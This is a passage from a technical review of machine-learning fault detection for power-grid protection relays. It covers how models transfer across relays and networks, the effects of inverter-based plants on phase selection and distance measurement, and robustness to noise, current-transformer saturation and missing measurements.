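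Even the sign of the correlation between distance and false trips is uncertain. FAU Pattern Recognition Lab's *Universal and Relay-Generalizable Machine Learning for Protection in Power Grids*, which describes the student project behind the paper, reports a moderate positive correlation. It also gives much higher false-trip rates than the paper, 45.1% at the training relay and 63.0% at other relays. Neither account explains these differences. Both report that false trips rise sharply at other relays while F1 barely changes, which makes this the more reliable finding.

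### How far the result reaches

These detectors were weak even in the setting where they were trained. Their accuracy there was 70.1%, only two percentage points better than always answering "fault", and they missed about 40% of faulted windows. Part of the difficulty was that a relay on one circuit had to detect faults on all the others. The perceptron also took raw, unscaled voltages and currents as input, which usually makes training harder.

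A convolutional network might transfer better or worse, and Nadayil Kizhakkethil and colleagues warn against applying the size of the effect to other architectures. A false indication in this experiment also means only that the model reported a fault somewhere, not that it would have opened a particular line. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that F1 can stay stable while the errors change in a dangerous way, but it is little help in estimating how many false trips a good detector would produce at a new relay.

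### Changes that leave the relay in place

Some shifts between training and test data do little harm. In the framework paper, Oelhaf and colleagues trained a perceptron on the PROTECT-90 faults in the lower 80% of the resistance range and tested it on the top 20%, then trained on the upper 80% and tested on the bottom 20%. Macro-F1 for the fault type was 0.975 on the high resistances and 0.979 on the low ones, compared with 0.991 when training and test faults came from the whole range. The average location error rose from 10.2% of line length to 10.3% at high resistance and 12.3% at low resistance.

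This result is compatible with the cross-relay failure because changing the fault resistance alters the inputs much less than moving to another relay. For the 90 kV fault at 30 km, with a reactance of 12 ohms and ignoring source impedance, raising the fault resistance from 8 to 10 ohms increases the total impedance from 14.4 to 15.6 ohms and lowers the current by about 8%. The same phases are still involved, and every input channel still comes from the same place. Moving to another relay can reverse the direction of the normal current and turn a fault on the relay's own line into one on a neighbouring line. The perceptron in the resistance test also had measurements from all eight relay locations, while each cross-relay detector had measurements from only one.

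Macro-F1 is also a more trustworthy measure in the resistance test. Almost 90% of the test's windows contain no fault onset, so false indications quickly outnumber correct ones. Labelling an extra 1% of those windows as faults would have lowered macro-F1 by about 0.04, more than twice the largest drop in the test.

PROTECT-90 covers resistances only up to 10 ohms, so the perceptron had to extrapolate by only a couple of ohms. Nobody tested the convolutional network this way. Abukhousa and colleagues did check their network separately for four resistance bands and for each combination of circuits in service. Its accuracy on fault type never fell below 99.35%, but its training data included all of these conditions.

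A change in operating conditions can be far more damaging, even on the same network. In EvEMTBench, Oelhaf and colleagues trained fault detectors on the simulations with varying operating states, then tested them on the simulations with a fixed operating state. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of faulted windows and the share of healthy windows that a detector classifies correctly. Guessing scores 0.5. Where validation had selected a deep network, scores generally stayed high, at about 0.99 on the double-circuit line with measurements from both ends.

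Random forests, which combine many decision trees, often failed. Validation had selected a random forest in eight of the twelve detection settings, but in several of these it then scored about 0.50 because it indicated a fault in almost every window. On the double-circuit line with one relay, the selected random forest scored 0.499, while a simple overcurrent threshold scored 0.916. Validation had not revealed this problem because it used familiar data. The forests used summary figures such as the highest and average current, which shift with load and source strength. This may explain the failures, but the benchmark does not isolate it as the cause.

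### Training on many random networks

If a model performs poorly on a new network because that network is unlike its training data, one remedy is domain randomisation, which means varying the training data enough to cover such differences. PROTECT-90 varies the data within a single network layout. EvEMTBench also varies the layout, using randomly generated networks at 20, 110 and 345 kV. Oelhaf and colleagues trained models on one voltage level at a time and tested them on four standard networks whose layouts were not used in training.

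The researchers compared a plain convolutional network, a deeper convolutional network with shortcut connections, a perceptron and a recurrent network, which processes samples in sequence. For each test they report the score of whichever network did best on validation data, so the published scores don't always come from a convolutional network.

Fault detection transferred well in most cases, with balanced accuracy between 0.87 and 0.98 without any training on the target network. But models trained at 345 kV with measurements from one end of the line failed completely on all three lower-voltage networks, scoring about 0.50, which is no better than chance. The detection task also leaves out switching events and relays on healthy lines, which makes the models look better than they are.

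The models identified fault type less reliably. With measurements from both ends, models trained at 345 kV scored only 0.27 to 0.36 on the lower-voltage networks. This is better than the 0.14 expected from guessing among seven fault classes, but far too low for selecting which phases to trip. Near-perfect classification scores on a familiar network, such as those on PROTECT-90, may therefore not carry over to a new one.

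Fault location using measurements from one end of the line did not transfer. Average errors were 27 to 34% of line length, compared with about 30% when always predicting the average position in the training data.

It is unclear why training at 345 kV transferred so badly. The groups of random networks differ in voltage, system frequency and number of simulations, and the benchmark cannot separate these effects. Frequency alone could matter, since a 50-millisecond window holds three cycles at 60 Hz but two and a half at 50 Hz. Randomisation helps with the quantities that the designer varies, and the 345 kV training set included no 110 kV lines.

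### Retraining on the new line

An engineer can also adapt a trained network to a new location by freezing its early convolutional layers and retraining only the last ones on examples from that location. The early layers respond to steps, slopes and relations between phases, which should be useful on any line. In the eleven-class version of the compact detector described earlier, retraining just the output layer would mean fitting 1,419 parameters instead of 130,379, which should take fewer examples.

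Shakiba and colleagues tried this in 2022 with LeNet-5, a small convolutional network designed to read handwritten digits. They trained it on a simulated 240 kV line 100 km long and transferred it to lines 12.5 to 800 km long. Its inputs were the strengths of the 60 Hz voltages and currents at one end of the line, plus the zero-sequence current. The table gives F1 scores for classifying the fault type.

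| Line length | Transferred unchanged | Last layers retrained | Trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5 km | 60.1% | 96.0% | 97.6% |
| 25 km | 61.9% | 95.3% | 97.5% |
| 50 km | 62.8% | 94.0% | 95.7% |
| 200 km | 66.2% | 91.9% | 93.2% |
| 400 km | 63.1% | 90.5% | 92.8% |
| 800 km | 51.3% | 84.1% | 88.8% |

Changing the line length alone made the network perform very poorly without retraining. Its accuracy still stayed near 91%, which obscured much of the decline, because the study's formula also counts every class the model correctly rules out. Retraining the last layers recovered most of the lost performance, but a network trained from scratch did better at every length.

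Shakiba and colleagues emphasise speed, since retraining took roughly half as long, but this saves less than an hour on an ordinary PC. Labelled faults are scarcer than computing time for a utility, and the researchers do not report how many they used for retraining. Their study therefore cannot show that a handful would be enough.

EvEMTBench makes a stricter comparison, between transferred models and fresh models trained only on the target network. After further training on that network, fault-type scores for the models from 345 kV rose to between 0.66 and 0.83, and detection scores generally reached 0.95 to 0.99. With measurements from both ends of the line, location errors fell to between 8 and 14% on the three high-voltage networks. Oelhaf and colleagues trained the fresh models with the same scaling and data. The confidence intervals of the two approaches overlapped in 66 of 72 comparisons.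 The transferred model did better in four of the other six, and the fresh model in two.

Once a utility has plenty of examples from its own line, starting from a model trained elsewhere brings no consistent gain. If it can simulate that line accurately, it may as well train a model from scratch on the simulated faults. Transfer would be more valuable with only a few dozen real recordings, but EvEMTBench used the full training set for each target network, which for the double-circuit network is more than 3,000 simulated faults.

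### Removing differences of scale

Engineers compare equipment of different sizes using per-unit values, which are measurements divided by a base value such as the line's rated voltage or current. A fault current of 3,000 amperes on a line rated at 600 amperes is 5 per unit, as is 10,000 amperes on a line rated at 2,000. If two circuits have the same per-unit impedances and run at the same frequency, their scaled fault waveforms are identical. A neural network trained on per-unit values therefore doesn't have to learn separately what counts as a large measurement at 345 kV and at 110 kV.

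Per-unit scaling is easy to apply and needs only nameplate data, but the transfer experiments above do not test it. It also does not remove many of the differences between relays, including source strength relative to the line and the direction of power flow. All eight relays in the cross-relay experiment are on one 110 kV network. If their lines have similar ratings, per-unit scaling would multiply the measurements at every relay by the same factors, and the differences between relays would remain.

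The transfer tests in EvEMTBench use a more drastic method. For each window, the software subtracts each channel's average and divides by that channel's standard deviation. This removes differences of scale between networks, but also between phases. If a fault from phase a to earth fills the whole window, the current on phase a no longer looks larger than the currents on the other two. The model then has to rely on the angles between phases, on decaying offsets, and on windows that include the start of the fault. This may help explain why fault-type classification transferred less well than fault detection. Per-unit scaling would keep the phases comparable, so the two methods are worth testing side by side.

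### Networks that take the grid's layout as input

A convolutional network takes a fixed list of channels in a fixed order. If a utility adds a line, a model that uses measurements from the whole grid has no input for the new line's measurements. A graph neural network avoids this by treating each measuring point or bus as a node and each connection as an edge. It computes a set of numbers for each node from that node's measurements, then repeatedly combines them with those of neighbouring nodes. It applies the same learned weights at every node, so it can run on a grid with a different number of buses.

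How a node combines its neighbours' numbers affects how well the model copes with a new layout. The common graph convolutional network gives the link between nodes u and v a weight of

1 / √(d(u) · d(v))

where d is a node's number of connections, counting one to itself. With three buses in a row, the middle one has d = 3 and the outer ones d = 2, so the middle node gives each neighbour a weight of 0.41. If a utility connects a fourth bus to the middle one, the weight of the original neighbours drops to 0.35 although their measurements are the same. Karabulut, Manna and Develder (2026), in *Robustness of Spatio-temporal Graph Neural Networks for Fault Location*, point to this dependence as a weakness when switches open and close on a distribution feeder. Graph attention networks instead calculate each weight from the data at the two nodes, so a model can learn which neighbours matter.

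Evidence for the advantage of graph networks comes from a distribution grid, not a transmission line. *Generalization of Graph Neural Network Models for Distribution Grid Fault Detection* (Karabulut, Manna and Develder, 2025) simulated single-phase-to-earth faults on a standard 123-node feeder, trained detectors with 11 measuring points and tested them with between 7 and 25. All the models had an F1 close to 1 with 11 points. With more points, the F1 of recurrent networks without a graph fell to about 0.4 or below. Most of the graph networks lost up to 25%, and the best attention network lost about 12%.

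That experiment changed the number of sensors but kept the same feeder. All the faults lasted exactly 20 milliseconds, and detecting them was easy enough that every model was nearly perfect on the sensor setup it was trained on. The result shows that an attention network can work with new sensors, which is useful, but adding sensors to the same feeder is a smaller change than moving the model to a new power network.

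In *A Graph Neural Network-Based Approach for Power System Protection*, Kordowich, Oelhaf and colleagues (2025) combine a graph neural network with domain randomisation so that the model can be used on other networks. They trained it on randomly generated grids to identify the faulted line and locate the fault, using measurements from each relay and from adjacent lines. They report that it worked without retraining on grids that were not in its training data, and that it tolerated missing measurements. With noisy measurements, it located faults more accurately than conventional distance protection and locators that use a communication link.

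Giving the model a graph of the grid is the most promising remedy for a utility that wants one model for many lines, because a waveform alone does not contain the grid's layout. However, the relay then depends on the graph being correct and current. If an operator opens a circuit and the graph still contains it, the model will combine measurements across a connection that no longer exists.

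## When inverters supply the fault current

Wind, solar and battery plants change fault waveforms more than a longer line or a higher fault resistance does, because their control software shapes the current. PROTECT-90 leaves that software out, so near-perfect scores on it are weak evidence of how well a model would diagnose faults on a line fed by one of these plants.

### Generators and inverters during a short circuit

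A synchronous generator, the kind used in coal, gas, nuclear and hydro plants, is a magnet spinning inside fixed coils. A short circuit lowers the voltage outside the machine, but the magnet keeps inducing a voltage inside it, and little besides the coils' reactance limits the current. *Impact of Inverter-Based Resources on the Protection of the Electrical Grid* (Slane and Mate, 2026) puts the fault current at five times rated current or more.

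An inverter produces alternating current by switching transistors rapidly on and off. Too much current would overheat the transistors, so the inverter's controls cap it. *Fault Contributions From Inverter-Based Resources* (Nagpal, Saeed and colleagues, 2025), a collection of about 30 field records, gives a typical cap of 1.0 to 1.3 times the rated current.

A 100 MVA plant on a 90 kV line has a full-load current of about 640 amperes. A generator of that size would drive at least 3,200 amperes into a nearby short circuit, while an inverter plant capped at 1.2 times full-load current would supply about 770. An overcurrent relay set to twice full load, or 1,280 amperes, would trip for the generator but not for the inverter. The inverter can reach about five times its rated current, but Slane and Mate note that this lasts only a few milliseconds.

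The angle of the current changes too. Most inverters on transmission networks are grid-following, meaning they track the angle of the grid voltage and inject current at whatever angle their software sets. A generator has no internal source of negative-sequence voltage, so it acts only as a reactance to negative-sequence current. For a fault in front of the relay, the negative-sequence current then leads the negative-sequence voltage by about 90 degrees. Many older inverter plants hold their negative-sequence current close to zero, and newer ones inject an amount their software calculates.

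### How a relay picks the wrong phase

The phase selector described at the start compares the angles of the negative- and zero-sequence currents. For a fault from phase b to earth, the negative-sequence current at the fault lags the zero-sequence current by 120 degrees. But the relay measures only the share of the current that comes from its own side. *Impact of Grid-Forming Inverters on Protective Relays* (2025) derives this share, which in simplified notation is

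I2(relay) = I2(fault) · Z(far) / (Z(near) + Z(far))

Z(near) is the negative-sequence impedance from the fault back through the relay to the source behind it, and Z(far) is the impedance on the other side of the fault. With generators at both ends, both are almost pure reactances, so the fraction is a positive real number and the current has the same angle at the relay as at the fault. With an inverter behind the relay, the angle of Z(near) depends on the inverter's controls.

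Nagpal and colleagues describe what followed on a 230 kV line to a 170 MW wind farm in August 2014. The turbines' generators connected to the grid directly, with converters feeding only their rotors. Phase b arced to earth, and about three cycles later the arc spread to phase c. Before it spread, the relay at the wind farm responded as follows:

1. The farm's negative-sequence current rose from almost nothing to about 90 amperes, enough for the relay to use.
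2. This current led the negative-sequence voltage by 155 degrees instead of about 90. The directional element, which checks that angle, confirmed a fault in front of the relay only momentarily.
3. The current lagged the zero-sequence current by less than 60 degrees instead of 120. The selector accepted anything within 60 degrees of the expected angle, so it identified phase a.
4. The measured impedance entered the earth-fault zone, but without steady confirmation of direction the distance element did not trip.

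At the other end of the line, the grid supplied the current and the angles were normal. The relay there tripped within a cycle and sent a signal that opened the breaker at the wind farm.

The two wrong angles have a common cause. A lead of 155 degrees corresponds to a mostly resistive source impedance with an angle of 25 degrees, while the angle of a generator's impedance would be close to 90 degrees. If this source impedance is much larger than the others, the fraction in the formula advances the current by about 65 degrees. The current then lags the zero-sequence current by about 55 degrees, which fits the record.

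Inverter plants often have large impedances. A formula in *Advanced Reactance Method* (Loebel, Polster and Jaeger, 2026) gives 241 ohms for a 1,000 MVA inverter plant at 380 kV, compared with 14 ohms for the strong grid at the other end of the simulated line.

With the narrower tolerance of 30 degrees described in *Impact of Grid-Forming Inverters on Protective Relays*, a lag of 55 degrees matches no fault type, so the relay would have left the phase unidentified instead of identifying the wrong one. Some relays switch to a voltage-based selector when the sequence currents are too small. That helps with plants that suppress negative-sequence current, but it would not have helped at the wind farm, where the current was large enough to use but had the wrong angle.

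### How the distance goes wrong

For a fault between phases b and c through a resistance R, Loebel and colleagues write the impedance that a distance relay measures as

Z(measured) = m · Z(line) + R · I(fault) / (Ib − Ic)

The first term is the true impedance to the fault. In the second, I(fault) is the current through the fault resistance, including the part that comes from the far end. With generators at both ends, this current is usually almost in phase with the current the relay measures, so the second term is nearly all resistance. The relay avoids most of the error by calculating distance from the reactance alone. An inverter's current can be far out of phase with the fault current, which makes part of the second term reactance. The error also grows because the inverter's current is small and is in the denominator.

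The simulated line is 50 km long, with a reactance of 12.1 ohms. Suppose a 2-ohm fault occurs at 80% of its length, the usual limit of zone 1, and the fault current is four times Ib − Ic and lags it by 65 degrees. The second term is then 8 ohms at −65 degrees. It reduces the measured reactance by 7.3 ohms, so the relay places the fault at 20% of the line's length.

Loebel and colleagues found errors of about that size in two of the four control modes they simulated. The table gives errors as a share of the line's reactance for the 2-ohm fault at 80%. Active current is in phase with the voltage and carries power, while reactive current is a quarter of a cycle out of phase.

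| Source behind the relay | Distance relay | Advanced Reactance Method |
|---|---|---|
| Inverter: reactive positive- and negative-sequence current | +10.7% | +0.1% |
| Inverter: active positive-, reactive negative-sequence current | −60.0% | +0.5% |
| Inverter: reactive positive-sequence current only | +13.1% | +0.1% |
| Inverter: active positive-sequence current only | −64.7% | +2.4% |
| Inverter beside a strong grid connection | +0.4% | Below 0.1% |
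| Strong grid connection alone | +0.2% | Below 0.1% |

A positive error delays the trip because the fault appears to be in zone 2. A negative error is more dangerous because it can make the relay trip at once for a fault beyond its own line. The last two rows show that the problem occurs only where inverters are the sole source behind the relay, but an operator can put a line in that position by switching out a neighbouring one. Higher fault resistance increases the error, which rises to 30.3% in the first row at 10 ohms.

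The method in the right-hand column uses a fixed rule and no learning. It estimates the far end's contribution from the negative-sequence voltage as well as the current, so it works even when the inverter supplies no negative-sequence current. It needs an estimate of the far grid's impedance, but in tests with wrong estimates the error at 80% stayed below 1.3%. The evidence is a simulation of phase-to-phase faults on one line, and the relay must already know which phases are involved. Even so, anyone proposing a learned fault locator for such lines should compare it with this method as well as with the ordinary distance relay.

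### What IEEE 2800 asks for

IEEE 2800, a 2022 standard for inverter plants on transmission networks, requires these plants to inject negative-sequence current during unbalanced faults. The current must grow with the negative-sequence voltage and lead it by 90 to 100 degrees, which is close to how a generator behaves. Slane and Mate explain that in the United States the standard binds a plant only where the responsible authority has adopted it. Many existing plants follow the older codes they were built under.

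Complying with IEEE 2800 doesn't guarantee a usable angle when the relay needs it. Kasztenny, Fischer and Hooshyar (2026), in *From Complexity to Consistency*, point out that the standard allows 2.5 cycles (42 milliseconds at 60 Hz) for the response and 4 cycles (67 milliseconds) for it to settle. A conventional relay uses about one cycle of data (17 milliseconds) to decide, and the fastest relays and breakers together can clear a fault in 25 milliseconds.

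The standard also lets the network owner and plant owner agree to give active current priority over reactive current during voltage disturbances. In the simulation above, replacing reactive with active positive-sequence current changed the distance error from +10.7% to −60.0%.

Germany has required negative-sequence current for longer. Slane and Mate cite simulations by Khan and colleagues in which plants followed the German code. The phase selector identified the fault correctly in some cases, but in others the inverter's current limit still caused it to misidentify the fault.

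### The case for a learned classifier

A selector based on sequence-current angles discards most of the data in the window. A neural network can also use the voltages, the harmonics and the first few milliseconds, before the inverter's controls take effect. It can combine these features without an engineer setting a threshold for each. Oelhaf and colleagues emphasise this advantage in their scoping review. *Deep learning based faulted phase selector for transmission networks* (2026) applies this reasoning to phase selection and describes a selector that runs in real time.

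A learned selector is most needed where a relay has only local measurements. Current-differential protection works well with inverters. It performed dependably for faults on and off the line in *Hardware in loop validation of a machine learning algorithm* (2026), which concerns a 230 kV line with an 80 MVA inverter plant at one of its three terminals. But differential protection needs a communication channel. When the channel fails, distance protection takes over, and the unreliable negative-sequence current at the inverter terminal becomes a problem again. A learned selector could help in that case, or on lines that trip single phases.

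### The case against: control code changes

The first cycles of an inverter's response depend on its control code, so a network trained on them learns the behaviour of that particular code. No standard prescribes that code. Manufacturers treat it as proprietary and often change it between models, so ten inverters on one grid may run ten different algorithms, as Slane and Mate observe. Kasztenny and colleagues warn that a firmware update or a changed setpoint can undermine protection that engineers designed around the old behaviour.

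Suppose a utility trains a phase selector while a nearby solar plant suppresses negative-sequence current. A year later, the plant's owner installs firmware that makes the plant inject it. The same short circuit on the unchanged line now produces a different waveform, and the utility may not know about the update.

Fixed rules are vulnerable to the same update but easier to recheck. An engineer can calculate the new angle and compare it with the selector's tolerance. A neural network has no such tolerance to look up, so the engineer must repeat the fault simulations and test the network again. Plant owners commonly supply a compiled model of their inverters, so the simulations can be run without the source code. The results depend on how closely that model matches the installed firmware.

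Recordings would help check the match. NERC's PRC-028-1 standard will require inverter plants to record disturbance data, though Slane and Mate described it in March 2026 as not yet enforceable.

Kasztenny and colleagues propose changing the inverter instead. It would hold its main controls at their pre-fault settings for at least two cycles and add the current that a simulated reactor would draw. Engineers could then predict the waveform without knowing the inverter's make or firmware. *A Protection-Interoperable Fault Ride-Through Control for Grid-Forming Inverters* (2025) likewise adapts grid-forming inverters, which set their own voltage instead of following the grid's, to suit the relay. If such designs became universal, learned classifiers would have a more stable input, but conventional selectors would also work again, leaving less reason to replace them.

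### Tests on a line from a solar plant

Bera and Pani (2025), in *Recurrence Plot and Change Quantile-based Deep Supervised and Semi-supervised Protection*, simulated 2,880 faults and 2,400 switching events on a 100 km line between a 100 MW solar plant and the grid. The inverters prioritised active power in half the cases and reactive power in the other half. They took one cycle of the three currents at the plant's end of the line, calculated 15 measures of how fast the current changes, arranged the differences between these measures as an image, and classified the image with a group of convolutional networks.

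The networks separated faults from switching events with 100% accuracy and identified the faulted phases with 98.61% accuracy. They got the phases wrong in three of 216 test faults, so the true error rate for phase identification could be about 4%. The networks placed only 90.23% of faults at the right position, and the scheme uses the position to decide whether a fault is on its own line.

Both priority modes appear in the training and test data. The faults also come from a fixed grid of parameter values, with six start times for each combination of the other parameters. If the split was random, almost every test fault has a counterpart in the training data that differs only in its start time.

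Bera and Pani then varied the plant. Detection accuracy was 100% with the original 400 solar units, 99.8% with 300 and 99.5% with 500. It was 99.6% when a wind farm replaced the solar plant. The paper does not make clear whether Bera and Pani retrained the networks for each case. If they did not, these results are strong evidence of transfer. The paper also gives no phase-selection score for the altered plants, although phase selection is where inverters cause conventional relays the most trouble.

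Their dataset is public, so a researcher could run a stricter test by training a phase selector only on the faults with active-power priority and testing it on those with reactive-power priority. A better test would hold out one manufacturer's control model, or train on one firmware version and test on the next. EvEMTBench's predefined shifts don't include changes of inverter control code either.

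### Changing the inverter share on a distribution feeder

Karabulut, Arowolo and colleagues (2026) trained and tested models under different conditions in *Assessing the Generalization of Graph Neural Networks for Fault Location*. The study used a 4.16 kV distribution feeder, not a transmission line, and its models locate faults instead of classifying them. The researchers connected solar, wind and battery units with a total capacity of 10%, 25% or 50% of the feeder's load. They simulated faults at 25 places, with resistances of 10 to 100 ohms, and trained the models on voltages from 25 measuring points.

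The best model combined a recurrent network with graph attention. The table gives its macro-F1 when the units were concentrated in parts of the feeder.

| Share in training | Tested at 10% | Tested at 25% | Tested at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 94.1% | 93.0% | 81.5% |
| 25% | 93.8% | 93.6% | 85.8% |
| 50% | 90.7% | 89.6% | 92.4% |

A model trained at 10% lost almost 13 points when tested at 50%, while one trained at 50% lost less than 2 points at 10%. This is probably because the simulations vary the units' output between zero and full, so training at 50% includes many moments of low generation, but training at 10% never includes high generation. Without its graph component, the same model fell to 73.5% when trained at 10% and tested at 50%, and a random forest fell as low as 47%.

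The asymmetry is a reason for a utility that expects more inverters on its network to simulate their future share as well as the present one. Karabulut and colleagues didn't test what happens when the control code changes. They varied the number and location of connected units, but not how different manufacturers' controls respond to a fault, and they gave their models the voltage magnitude once per millisecond, without the waveform inside each cycle.

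## Imperfect measurements and disturbances that resemble faults

Instrument transformers, filters and communication links distort the waveform before it reaches a relay, even on a line without inverters. PROTECT-90 leaves out these distortions and every disturbance except short circuits, so scores on it are weak evidence of how a model handles poor measurements or harmless events.

### Between the conductor and the model

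Noise and rounding add a small error to every sample. Engineers state the size of the noise as a signal-to-noise ratio in decibels:

SNR = 20 · log10(signal / noise)

At a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 dB, the noise is 10% of the signal, and at 10 dB it is 32%. The French recordings have much less noise than either, because their 4.3-ampere steps give a ratio of about 48 dB for a current of 300 amperes.

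Many high-voltage lines use capacitive voltage transformers. When a nearby fault makes the line voltage collapse, energy stored in the transformer distorts its output for about a cycle. A distance relay can then underestimate the distance to the fault, especially where the source behind the relay is weak, so some relays slightly delay their zone 1 decision.

Measurements from different substations also need a common clock. At 6,400 samples per second, a clock error of four samples is 0.6 milliseconds, or 11 degrees of a 50 Hz wave. On a healthy line carrying 600 amperes, the currents at the two ends would then appear to differ by about 118 amperes, and a current-differential relay must not trip on that difference.

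A relay can also lose a measurement channel. If a voltage-transformer fuse blows, the relay measures zero volts, which looks like a short circuit right beside the substation. Conventional relays therefore block the distance element when the voltage vanishes but the current does not change. An intruder with access to the measurements could also falsify them, which is a problem for both cybersecurity and model design.

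### How saturation removes part of the wave

A current transformer measures line current through magnetic flux in an iron core. The flux builds up while the current flows in one direction and falls when the current reverses. Once the core can carry no more flux, the transformer's output collapses until the current next reverses.

The sketch shows one cycle of fault current when the transformer's core can carry only half the flux swing needed to reproduce it. The # marks are samples that the transformer reproduces, and the o marks show the true current where the transformer's output is close to zero.

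```
+98% |         #  o
+83% |      #        o
+56% |   #              o
+20% |#                    o
  0% |----------------------------------------------
-20% |                        #                    o
-56% |                           #              o
-83% |                              #        o
-98% |                                 #  o
```

The 50 Hz component of what remains is 59% of its true size and about 32 degrees ahead of its true angle. For the earlier fault at 30 km, a distance relay would calculate a reactance of 17 ohms instead of 12 and place the fault at 43 km. It would still trip at once, but a fault at 60 km would appear to be at 85 km, beyond zone 1, and the relay would wait before tripping. The handbook of the PSCAD simulation software calls this under-reach.

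Most saturation comes from the offset in the fault current. WECC's *Relaying Current Transformer Application* (2014) gives the worst case as

i(t) = I · [cos ωt − exp(−R · t / L)]

where I is the peak of the symmetrical wave, and R and L are the resistance and inductance of the primary circuit. The second term pushes the flux in the same direction cycle after cycle, so saturation mostly affects alternate half-cycles. By a common rule, a transformer that must reproduce a full offset needs 1 + X/R times the voltage capability that the symmetrical current requires. Where the reactance X is 15 times the resistance, that means 16 times, and WECC notes that such requirements are often impractical.

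Some flux can also stay in the core after a breaker interrupts a fault. If the breaker recloses half a second later and the fault is still there, the core starts closer to saturation and may reach it sooner. PROTECT-90 contains no reclosing, so adding saturation to its existing faults would still leave out this case.

Saturation takes time to develop. In the sketch, the first 5 milliseconds of each half-cycle are correct, so a classifier with a very short window might decide before the distortion begins.

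### Training on clean data, testing on degraded data

In their August 2026 framework paper, Oelhaf and colleagues trained a perceptron and gradient-boosted trees on clean PROTECT-90 waveforms and then degraded the test windows. They added random noise, clipped the currents at a fraction of their peak to imitate saturation, and shifted each relay's samples independently to imitate timing errors. The windows were 20 milliseconds long and came from all eight relay locations.

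| Degradation | Level | Macro-F1, perceptron | Macro-F1, trees | Location error, perceptron | Location error, trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.991 | 0.745 | 10.2% | 14.8% |
| Noise | 20 dB | 0.989 | 0.592 | 10.5% | 14.9% |
| Noise | 10 dB | 0.982 | 0.274 | 12.6% | 15.8% |
| Clipped current | 50% of peak | 0.982 | 0.682 | 15.9% | 17.4% |
| Clipped current | 30% of peak | 0.959 | 0.534 | 24.4% | 20.6% |
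| Timing error | 2 samples | not reported | not reported | 12.3% | 15.1% |
| Timing error | 4 samples | 0.983 | 0.682 | 15.1% | 15.3% |

The perceptron's fault classification barely worsens, but under the heaviest clipping its location error is about as large as the error from always guessing the middle of the line. The trees locate faults less accurately on clean data, but their error grows by a factor of 1.4 at worst, compared with 2.4 for the perceptron, and they locate faults more accurately than the perceptron under the heaviest clipping. The perceptron is better at classification, because the trees' classification gets much worse under noise.

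A utility that chose a fault locator by its score on clean data could therefore choose the one that performs worse when a current transformer saturates. But the perceptron has the lower location error in all the other rows, so the trees do better only under severe distortion. The researchers ran the trees only with default settings, and with these the trees classify faults poorly even on clean data. The tests also left out the convolutional network, which had the best classification score on clean data.

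The perceptron's 0.959 may be optimistic, because clipping is milder than real saturation. Cutting a sine wave off at half its peak reduces its 50 Hz component to 61%, almost the same loss as in the sketch, but leaves its angle unchanged. Clipping also limits each current channel in proportion to that channel's own peak, so the faulted phase still carries the largest current. Real saturation tends to distort the faulted phase most, which can make it look more like the healthy ones.

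Nobody ran the same tests on the conventional locators, but the two-ended formula from earlier gives a rough check of the effect of timing errors. For a solid short circuit, a clock error between the stations makes no difference, because the calculated voltage at the fault is zero from either end. With a fault resistance of 5 ohms and the same currents as before, a four-sample error moves the estimated location by about 2.5 km on the 100 km line, roughly half the increase in the perceptron's average error.

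### Missing sensors and slower sampling

Two companion studies removed measurements altogether. *Robustness Evaluation of Machine Learning Models for Fault Classification and Localization* (Oelhaf, Pashaei and colleagues, 2025) used a perceptron with 50-millisecond windows on the same 9,022 faults. Tuned settings gave this perceptron a lower location error than the one above.

| Input | F1, fault type | Location error |
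|---|---|---|
| Complete, 6,400 Hz | 0.990 | 7.8% |
| No voltages | about 0.990 | 13.4% |
| No currents | about 0.990 | 20.6% |
| One phase missing | 0.85 to 0.87 | about 9.8% |
| Middle substation missing | within 0.5% of complete input | 15.9% |
| Sampled at 400 Hz | 0.985 | 8.2% |
| Sampled at 100 Hz | 0.894 | 14.7% |

Losing the measurements from one phase harms classification more than losing all the current measurements. The network can still find the phases whose voltage sags without currents, but if phase a is missing, it has to infer what happened there from the other two. Sampling at 100 Hz gives only two samples per cycle of a 50 Hz wave, and both can fall at zero crossings.

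The paper does not make clear whether the researchers retrained the perceptron for each case. They probably did for the lower sampling rates, since a perceptron needs a fixed number of inputs. If they also retrained it for the missing sensors, those scores are for a model trained to work without them. A model in service would lose sensors without warning, and its score could fall much further.

In *Impact of Data Sparsity on Machine Learning for Fault Detection*, Oelhaf, Kordowich and colleagues (2025) tested a random forest on 4,000 simulated three-phase faults. It detected faults equally well without current measurements, but its F1 score for identifying the faulted line fell from 0.997 to 0.443, because parallel circuits share the same voltages. Removing one phase made almost no difference because a three-phase fault changes all phases alike, so this result does not contradict the perceptron's.

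The effect of missing data depended on where the gap fell. In a 50-millisecond window, a 40-millisecond gap starting after the first 5 milliseconds lowered the detection F1 by only 0.9%. Lengthening the gap to 45 milliseconds cut the F1 to 0.672, because the longer gap also removed the last 5 milliseconds, which hold the newest samples and are the most likely to contain the fault. When a communication link fails in service, the newest samples go missing, so a test that places every gap in the middle of the window would overstate detection performance.

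### How conventional relays restrain

Energising a transformer can saturate its core. The transformer then draws large pulses of current, mostly in one direction, which die away over many cycles. These pulses differ between phases, so they can resemble an unbalanced fault. They also contain a strong second harmonic, at 100 Hz on a 50 Hz network. If the current were only the positive half of each sine wave, the second harmonic would be 42% of the 50 Hz component. Many relays block sensitive elements when this share exceeds about 15 to 20%.

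Second-harmonic restraint can delay a trip for a real fault, because a saturated current transformer also produces harmonics. The restraint also needs about a full cycle of data to separate 100 Hz from 50 Hz, and a learned classifier that decides after 5 milliseconds has only a quarter of a cycle.

Switching in a capacitor bank causes a large, fast oscillation, which *Cause Identification of Electromagnetic Transient Events using Spatiotemporal Feature Learning* (2019) attributes to the rush of current from the system's sources into the bank. Energising a line has a similar effect because the line's own capacitance has to charge. Conventional relays remove most of the oscillation by filtering out everything except the 50 or 60 Hz component, and a short delay lets the rest die away. A convolutional network's filters often respond to the steps and steep slopes that a relay discards.

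In a power swing, groups of generators speed up and slow down relative to each other after a disturbance. Take the 40-ohm line from earlier with equal voltage sources behind 10 ohms of reactance at each end. If the sources are an angle δ apart, a distance relay at one end measures

R = 30 · cot(δ/2), X = 20

At 30 degrees, R is 112 ohms, far outside the relay's zones. At 180 degrees, R is zero, and the relay measures exactly what it would for a three-phase fault halfway along the line.

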